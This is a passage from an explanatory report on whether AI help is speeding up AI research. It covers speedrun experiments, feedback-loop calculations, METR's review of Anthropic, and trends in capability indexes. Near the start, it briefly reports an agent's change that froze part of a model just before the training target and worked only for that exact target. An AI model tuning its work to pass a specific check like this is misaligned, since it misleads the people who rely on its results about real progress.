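Some of the confirmed gains weren't very useful either. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's was worth adding to the shared program. He would have rejected one change that froze part of the model just before it reached the target, because it worked only for that exact target. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, but described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings.

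Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up used chips inefficiently. A more efficient set-up would make the same improvements cheaper, but METR doubts it would lead to larger improvements. The starting program already contained some AI contributions, so agents may have had fewer easy improvements left to find.

The newest models could do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. On Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, newer models keep improving their results for longer. After the first 30 of their 40 chip hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs got better, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. If agents eventually no longer run out of ideas before people do, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon to measure. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI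 research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

### Improving only one of two components

AI-assisted progress can also stall because agents are good at improving only part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that depends on two processes, each of which uses compute. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A is given by

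1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, so the formula adds up the compute that each process uses. Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, so A is 1, and AI then doubles A₂ every year while A₁ stays the same.

| Year | A₁ | A₂ | A | Growth in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
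| 4 | 2 | 32 | 1.88 | 6% |

Overall growth fades even though AI improves its own component at the same rate every year. By the fourth year, the other process uses 94% of the compute, so further improvements to AI's component can save little, and A can never rise above 2. Amdahl's law applies here to the computer's work, as it did earlier to the researcher's.

The limit applies even if A₂ improves faster each year. If AI doubled A₂ in the first year, quadrupled it in the second and multiplied it by eight in the third, overall efficiency would grow by 33%, 33% and 11%. After the first two years, researchers might reasonably think they had found a lasting source of faster progress. If people keep improving A₁ in the meantime, overall growth eventually slows to the rate at which A₁ improves.

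There can also be a limit on how much a single component can improve. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations already gets half of a chip's theoretical performance, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code measures work of this kind, so the large yearly gains on that test may be weak evidence about parts of AI development that are harder to improve.

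Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as running finished models more efficiently or getting better answers from them. They expect less help with new model designs, where checking takes far more. Companies would then see a burst of progress in the easily checked work, which would continue only if AI began to help with new designs too.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

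Models' capabilities can also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. A model could become very good at optimising algorithms without getting much better at, for example, running a business. Because AI research uses only the narrow capabilities, it could speed up without the broad ones improving as much.

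How much broad capabilities grow depends on their elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Suppose efficiency doubles in a year and the elasticity is 0.5. Broad capabilities then grow by 41%. A few years later, efficiency triples in a year, but the elasticity has fallen to 0.2 because the remaining skills need data the company doesn't have. Broad capabilities now grow by only 25%. Progress at most other work has slowed down even though algorithmic progress has sped up.

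Real capabilities don't divide this neatly. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and could eventually spread further. The rejected papers suggest that improving algorithms may also require people to decide what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an idea. If so, AI research needs some fairly broad skills, and faster progress on easily checked tasks might not speed up even that research.

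### People and AI working together

Most of these tests measured what agents can do alone, but an agent that does poor research by itself might still help a person do good research much faster. For example, the agents that wrote the rejected papers handled all of the engineering, and a researcher could have told them which data to use and when to change course.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own work. It says that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so if Claude does almost everything else, each person can direct far more research, even if Claude never develops good judgement. If direction-setting were 5% of the work and everything else took no time, research could go up to 20 times faster. The real limit is much lower, since experiments still take time and someone has to check the results. Anthropic also reports that its staff now come up with far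 more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

Some experimental evidence supports having people and AI agents work together. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) tests a research system with and without human help on 25 topics. The system scored 0.648 when people worked alongside it and 0.596 when it ran alone. Human help raised its score for writing code only slightly, from 0.938 to 0.968, but raised its score for analysing results from 0.442 to 0.523. The gains were largest on the kind of work that agents also did poorly in the other studies. However, the system's own developers ran this comparison, and it measured the quality of the work rather than the time it took.

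METR expects a person with an agent to outperform either one alone, if the person uses the agent at the right times. People don't always choose those times well. In METR's 2025 trial, developers were free to decide when to use AI and still took longer with it.

How much a person can gain also depends on how much attention each agent needs. In the ten-week project on neural network designs, someone spent one to two hours a day watching the agent while it was active, and occasionally stepped in to redirect it. At that rate, one researcher could watch four to eight such projects in an eight-hour day, if there were enough chips for all of them, but would have no time for anything else. In mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were already doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. As that ratio rises, researchers must either step in less often or spend more of their day stepping in.

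A direct test would be to give people with and without AI help the same kind of research problem and compare what they achieve on the same budget. METR thinks this would be very informative but difficult to organise.

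## Whether faster research compounds

AI progress can speed itself up, because better methods produce more capable models, which help find the next methods. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Research keeps speeding up by itself only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

### Why a lasting boost can have a temporary effect

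Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new discoveries depend on research effort and on how much researchers have already found. A simple version of it (in suitable units) is

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = research effort ÷ algorithmic efficiency

When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers need twice as much effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. With constant effort, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before, but if effort triples every year, efficiency can triple every year too.

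Suppose the imaginary laboratory triples its research effort each year by hiring and buying chips, and that AI tools multiply that effort by 1.3, as in the first table of the report's example, and keep doing so indefinitely. The first table leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which the next table includes.

| Years since the tools arrived | Growth rate of efficiency, compared with no tools | Pace of progress, in index points a year | Level of efficiency, compared with no tools |
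|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30% | 19.1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | +8% | 17.5 | 1.20 |
| 2 | +3% | 17.1 | 1.27 |
| 3 | +1% | 17.0 | 1.29 |

Without the tools, the pace would be 16.9 points a year throughout. The tools keep helping, but the faster start brings the laboratory to harder problems sooner. After three years it is about three months ahead, and the lead has almost stopped growing.

There is a lot of evidence that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies showing that steady growth has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and similar estimates for software and AI algorithms. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, even as progress sped up.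 The NanoGPT speedrun is a small exception, since the human effort needed for a 1% speed-up barely changed while the training time halved.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

To keep raising the pace, AI's contribution has to keep growing as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates without more staff or compute if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

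- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find.
- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while staff and chips stay the same.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is how many index points a laboratory gains from better methods with the same training compute. It is the gain for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

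The product can be called the strength of the loop. When it is above 1, a gain in efficiency adds more research effort than the laboratory needs to offset the extra difficulty, so growth speeds up. At 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, growth slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is 1. They use one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too. They base that assumption on staff numbers, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. This shortcut works only if algorithmic progress has been roughly steady.

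They set the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5, the same value that the report's example uses. The condition then becomes

1 × 6.5 × (response of research effort) > 1

so one index point must add at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. (This is a continuous rate, which compounds to about 17% over a whole point.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

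For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much recent models have sped up engineers, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, studies hadn't conclusively shown any speed-up. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% a point. This puts the loop's strength at about 0.56, which they conclude isn't currently enough to sustain acceleration.

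They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker. The poll asked about Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so if Mythos Preview scores higher on the index, each point added less than 9%. In their METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say the most uncertain part is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve.

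### How easily the verdict changes

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The recalculations below use the paper's formula, but the paper doesn't contain them.

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research would rise to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, and the bar would fall from 15% to about 7%. The observed 9% would exceed that, so the loop would already sustain itself. The tenfold figure comes from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that covers all the methods used to build a model. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. But another estimate for the whole process is only 3.5-fold, which would leave the bar at about 13%.

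The change also assumes that research effort still only triples each year. If AI agents had already raised that to fivefold, the bar would be about 11%, and 9% would again be too low.

Changing only one number creates a further problem. Tenfold growth in efficiency, combined with 4.5-fold growth in training compute, would raise capabilities by 25 index points a year if each unit of the logarithm still added 6.5 points, but Claude's 16-point rise took more than a year. To keep the pace at the example's 17 points a year, the 6.5 would have to fall to about 4.4. The bar would then also be about 11%, and the original conclusion would not change.

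Accounting for experimental compute makes the loop weaker. Research effort includes this compute as well as labour, but the fourfold uplift is a gain only in what people produce. If labour has a share of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per index point. This calculation assumes that the poll measured only people's output, that experimental compute didn't change, and that labour's share stayed the same as AI improved. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that effort tends to rise less than human productivity, but don't adjust the 9% figure for this.

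The next table combines these changes with two lower estimates of uplift, Kwa's 2.5 and Redwood Research's 1.55. Each entry is the strength of the loop, which must exceed 1 for faster research to compound.

| Researcher uplift over 16 points | Efficiency triples yearly | Triples, labour share 0.55 | Efficiency grows tenfold yearly | Tenfold, labour share 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1.18 | 0.65 |
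| 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 1.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Only one of the twelve combinations passes, and it combines the highest uplift with the fastest algorithmic progress. But the entries differ by more than a factor of ten, so the calibration is a weak basis for ruling anything out.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using spending to estimate how far research effort rises as models improve. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by the value of a better model, measured in extra copies of the old one. Past estimates imply that a gain of one index point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. If a laboratory spent a tenth of its research budget on running models, one point would add only 1.5–3% to its research effort, and the loop would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

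This method assumes that companies already divide their budgets sensibly, and it uses estimates from 2023. Nobody outside the companies knows the true spending share. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding has increased a hundredfold, which suggests that this part of the loop is changing quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues take the 6.5 from how index scores rise with training compute, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. That assumption may not hold, because Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some methods help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme case, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could keep finding better algorithms but eventually gain nothing from them. However, companies may have found such methods because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have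 more reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they have.

### A weak loop can still raise the pace

The condition tests whether acceleration would continue if staff and compute stopped growing. In practice, companies keep hiring and buying chips, and a loop with strength below 1 still magnifies the effect of the added staff and chips.

If the strength is 0.5, each gain in capability eventually leads to another half as large, then a quarter as large, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original gain. If outside inputs grow steadily and the loop's strength s stays constant, the same model gives a long-run pace of

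pace without the loop ÷ (1 − s)

A strength of 0.1 raises the pace by 11%, and 0.31 raises it by 45%. At 0.5, the imaginary laboratory's pace would gradually double, from 17 index points a year to 34, and then stop rising. If the laboratory stopped hiring and adding compute, progress would slow.

Unlike in the earlier example, where AI multiplied research effort by a constant 1.3, AI here becomes more useful with every index point, so the higher pace lasts. The acceleration is attributable to AI but is not self-sustaining.

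Sales can also strengthen the loop: more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calibration because they expect it to work more slowly. They include it in a fuller model, where the combined strength of the feedback loops must be above 1. If better algorithms contributed 0.56, revenue would have to contribute more than 0.44.

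It's hard to estimate whether revenue could do that. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors finance much of the companies' spending. New chips also need power and buildings. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

The 9% figure is an average over 16 index points, but the latest points matter most for what happens next. If the first ten points raised uplift from 1 to 1.2 and the last six raised it from 1.2 to 4, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last six would have added about 20%, well above the 15% bar. With a labour share of 0.55, each would have added 11%, which is still below the bar.

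Cunningham and colleagues think research productivity is probably becoming more responsive to improvements in models. They point out that it increased much more from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that can barely write a sentence doesn't help a researcher, however much it improves on its predecessor. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though they think it isn't happening now.

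Anthropic's leaders argue that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in four years models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In May 2026, Jack Clark told Axios that his institute at Anthropic was seeing signs of AI helping to speed up AI research (quoted in PJ Media, 2026). He said that people have so far had to supply the ideas for improving the technology, and that a system that could generate those ideas itself would be new.

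Fortune (2026) reports that Clark and his co-author Marina Favaro say that Anthropic is heading towards full recursive self-improvement, and that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Clark has given a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, but this forecast of automation doesn't estimate how fast progress would be. In August 2025, superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) gave a median 8% chance that growth in effective compute, meaning training compute times algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Experts gave a 20% chance.

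Amodei's and Clark's claims show that part of the loop exists, but not how strong it is. AI could write most of a company's code and the loop's strength could still be 0.1 or 0.2.

Newer evidence suggests the loop may be stronger than those values imply. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, Noahpinion reports.

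A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1, because a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace too. A stronger loop that has only begun to act could also double it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

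Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by exactly how much. He defended the redactions partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

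### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The earlier table gives the same range if labour's share is 0.55, efficiency triples each year and uplift is between 1.55 and 2.5. So Naam may disagree with Cunningham and colleagues only about how much AI now adds to research, and not about how the loop works.

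Naam expects rapid progress and agrees that AI already helps improve AI. His main objection is that automating research wouldn't remove diminishing returns, because improvements would keep getting harder to find even if agents did all the coding and research. He doubts such agents could set off runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough.

The spending method gives a rough test of this argument. Suppose AI replaces all human labour, labour keeps its share of 0.55, and one index point is worth 15–30% more copies of a model. The loop's strength would then be between 0.54 and 1.07. Full automation would greatly strengthen the loop but probably leave it just short of 1, the level at which it sustains itself. If experimental compute mattered less, the same automation could easily take it past that level.

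Naam also uses OpenAI's records of how its agents do on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. He estimates that their 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. The July results were no better than the average for the year so far. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's general capability score, he would have expected a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. He also notes that Anthropic reported AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its research tasks, but completing none autonomously.

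These figures are good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers. They are weaker evidence about the loop's current strength, because an agent that needs a short hint every 15 minutes can still save someone days of work. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. But the need for human help matters more if the number of people stops growing, since each person can supervise only a limited number of agents.

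More agents may not solve this problem. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel gets through more problems, but that its benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. Better models might also create a loop by finding ways to run more agents on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is weak at present, because agents in METR's speedrun test gained little after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

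According to Noahpinion, one of Naam's original arguments was that no acceleration was visible. METR's report on Anthropic has weakened that argument because it included models the company hadn't released. The report doesn't refute Naam's argument about diminishing returns, which allows for a faster pace that eventually levels off.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly. Noahpinion reports his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from struggling with simple sums to solving famous problems in a few years. He thinks persistent agents can find many easy improvements in both fields that people have missed. The comparison works best for results that agents can check with little time or compute, which excludes many new training methods.

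### How long each round takes

The calculations above treat every improvement as if it helped researchers immediately. But a laboratory has to train a new model and put it to work before the model can help find the next improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

Suppose each generation of models is twice as capable as the last, on some suitable scale, and takes six months to build. Capability then grows exponentially, fourfold a year. If the improvement factor instead rises with each generation (twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold), growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on any given date. For capability to approach infinity by a fixed date, build times must keep getting shorter. If generations took six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many would fit into one year.

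*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore concludes that this kind of runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. A laboratory can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by giving its agents better tools. But as long as important improvements need months-long training runs, even a loop with a strength well above 1 can't produce an explosion overnight.

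## Reading acceleration from capability trends

People outside an AI company can't see how much its own AI tools add to its research, but they can see the models it releases. If those models start improving faster, AI-assisted research may be the reason, but bigger training runs, more staff or a new training method could also explain it.

### How fast models have improved

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. Two lines beat a single line in 80–90% of resampled versions of the data, depending on the statistical test, so the slope probably did change. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% intervals run from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and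 from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using scores it collected in September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to older kinds of model. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kinds.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the newest record in November with a score of 174. Epoch AI's trend line would have reached about 168 by then, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore about five months ahead of the trend, but one score isn't enough to establish that the trend has sped up.

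Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in one edition and trailed it slightly in a later one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change in statistical method, so scores from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

Time horizons grow exponentially, so people usually describe their growth by how long they take to double. METR's original estimate was seven months. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new figures that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means doubling every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as before. Using METR's figures up to late 2025, Epoch AI had found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024. The estimated acceleration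 therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks and dates.

METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its confidence interval for the time horizon of o1-preview, released in September 2024, ran from 12 to 41 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could then give only a lower bound of 16 hours. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. Time horizons are therefore least informative about 2026, when AI help with research was probably greatest.

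Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: on the benchmark, a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR had measured time horizons of 16 hours or more on its benchmark months earlier.

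A constant gap between benchmarks and real work wouldn't matter here, because both would improve at the same rate. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, based on the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. Progress has been fast at lower success rates, though. The agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. If the tasks in each group were equally hard in both months, the agents did better after seven months on tasks twice as long.

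### How much faster research would move the index

The formula behind the imaginary laboratory's pace also shows how much the index would rise if AI sped up algorithmic progress. It uses inputs from Cunningham and colleagues, but the calculation is not theirs:

points gained per year = 6.5 × (ln a + ln t)

Here a is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and t is the factor by which training compute grows. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress doubles ln a, so threefold yearly growth becomes ninefold.

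| Scenario | Efficiency growth per year | Compute growth per year | Points from efficiency | Points from compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 7.1 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Algorithmic progress twice as fast | 9-fold | 4.5-fold | 14.3 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Algorithmic progress 3.4 times as fast | 40-fold | 4.5-fold | 24.0 | 9.8 | 33.8 |
| Compute growth twice as fast | 3-fold | 20-fold | 7.1 | 19.6 | 26.7 |
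| Algorithmic progress twice as fast, compute growth much slower | 9-fold | 1.5-fold | 14.3 | 2.6 | 16.9 |

Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress makes the index rise only 1.4 times as fast, because more than half of the original gain comes from compute. Algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.4 times as fast to double the pace of the index. In the last row, algorithmic progress doubles in speed but the index rises no faster than before, because slower growth in training compute cancels out the gain.

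Nobody outside the imaginary laboratory could detect its pace rising from 17 points a year to 19. Epoch AI used 17 record-setting models to estimate the slope since 2024, and its range was still 13 to 18 points a year. The two extra points after a year would also be smaller than the error in a single score. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

The formula assumes that efficiency and compute are interchangeable, that 6.5 stays constant, and that both inputs grow steadily. It doesn't fit the past very well. It gives 17 points a year, somewhat more than the 14 that Epoch AI measured among reasoning models. The error is much larger before April 2024, when the index rose by only 8.3 points a year. Compute growth alone should have added 9.8, which would imply that algorithms got worse. Leading companies' training runs may have grown more slowly than 4.5-fold a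 year in that period, or 6.5 may be the wrong value for it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also disagree. Ho and colleagues combined their capability scores with training compute data and found that the compute a company needs to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the formula gives about 21 points a year.

These estimates are uncertain partly because researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers instead treat it as the part of the rise in capability that isn't due to training compute. Any error in the compute figures therefore becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

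GPT-5 shows how much this matters. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4, which came out 2.4 years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, with a plausible range for GPT-5 of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The table shows how fast algorithmic efficiency must have grown in each case, according to the formula.

| Training compute of GPT-5 | Points due to extra compute | Points left for better algorithms | Yearly growth in efficiency |
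|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | −0.3 | 24.5 | 4.8-fold |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 | 16.8 | 2.9-fold |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 14.7 | 9.5 | 1.8-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress is 2.6 times as fast in the first row as in the last. Uncertainty about one model's compute could therefore hide a doubling in the speed of algorithmic progress, or falsely suggest one. The true uncertainty is larger, because the table holds GPT-4's compute fixed, and that is also a rough estimate.

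### Why AI-assisted research doesn't explain the 2024 break

AI tools were probably too weak in 2024 to have nearly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's engineers merged no more code per day that year than in 2021, and even in early 2025 AI slowed the developers in METR's trial.

Reasoning models are a better explanation. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate for the break, but the method could account for that gap. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so if scores jumped suddenly in September, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach the new scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tried separate lines that didn't have to meet. On three of its four measures, those lines predicted later scores best, and they showed a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times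 as fast.

Epoch AI can't say which part of the change mattered most. Within a few months, companies began using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Models also began to write out their reasoning, and companies let them use more compute on each question. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure uses WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

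A boost from reinforcement learning may also fade. Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for it as for the rest of training. The company can multiply that amount by 100 while only doubling its total training compute. After that, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected growth in time horizons to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

If AI-assisted research became important just as this boost faded, the index could keep rising in a nearly straight line. An outsider would see 14 points a year throughout, even though the cause had changed.

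### Why a steady trend doesn't rule out AI's help

AI can also keep progress from slowing. Suppose research effort at the imaginary laboratory used to triple every year, which was just enough to triple algorithmic efficiency each year as new improvements became harder to find. The laboratory then hires and buys chips more slowly, so its effort only doubles each year. Without AI, efficiency growth would gradually fall to twofold a year, and the laboratory's pace would drop from 17 points a year to about 14. If AI adds enough to keep effort tripling, the pace stays at 17. The trend looks the same as before, even though AI now contributes almost three points a year.

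A faster rise in the index can also be wrongly credited to AI when it comes from more staff, computing capacity or funding, all of which have grown severalfold in a few years. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Statistical methods can separate causes only if the causes vary independently, and these have all grown together. AI use is especially hard to separate from computing capacity because companies with more chips can also run more agents.

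A sudden change in one input would help separate the causes of progress. If a chip shortage stopped training compute from growing for a year while companies kept improving their AI tools, continued progress would be evidence of better algorithms, though it wouldn't show whether people or AI had found them.

### Delays between research and release

A new model reflects research that its developers did months earlier, before they trained and tested it. A constant delay makes an acceleration appear later but doesn't change its size. Suppose a laboratory releases each model six months after its methods are ready. If AI started to speed up the laboratory's research in October, outsiders would see no effect in its released models until April.

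A change in the delay between research and release can distort the trend. If a laboratory cuts its delay from six months to three over the course of a year, that year's releases will include 15 months of research. Its public scores will rise by 21 points instead of the usual 17, although the research went no faster. Holding models back for longer safety tests would have the opposite effect. A company can also create an apparent jump by releasing one very large model after several small updates.

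METR's study of Anthropic shows how much unreleased models can affect the reading of a capability trend. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found the pace had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Internal models also scored above the old trend, which makes it much harder to argue that scores jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. Zvi says that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

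The public scores give the same impression. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The pace since then depends on where the calculation stops, as the next table shows.

| Last model included | Score | Points a year since Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) | 157.7 | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
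| Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 162.5 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by 11 November 2026) | 174 | 24.2 | 1.9 times |

In June, the estimate rose from 1.3 to 1.7 because of one model that Anthropic released 12 days after the previous one. The November score makes a one-time jump a less likely explanation, since the faster pace continued for another five months. The agreement with METR's figure is encouraging, but each calculation uses only two scores, and the last score may come from a different version of the index.

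A change at one company can also be hard to see in an industry-wide trend. OpenAI released 10 of the 13 record-setting models that Epoch AI used for its reasoning trend, and Anthropic released one. Anthropic could therefore have sped up for months without changing the trend if it was still catching up with the best models.

Even a clear doubling of the pace at Anthropic would not show what caused it. By the earlier formula, if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year to double the pace from 17 points. That would be surprising, so an outsider might reasonably suspect that compute had grown faster instead. METR could dismiss that explanation because Anthropic let it see its compute figures.

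### What counts as faster on a capability scale

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. Reasoning models have improved by about the same amount each year on Epoch AI's index, while time horizons, measured in hours, have risen by a larger amount every year. Both measures cover much the same models, but someone who looked only at the hours would see continual acceleration.

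In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure can settle whether AI progress is accelerating. That would require a scale on which each extra point means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score may be a huge improvement in usefulness or a trivial one.

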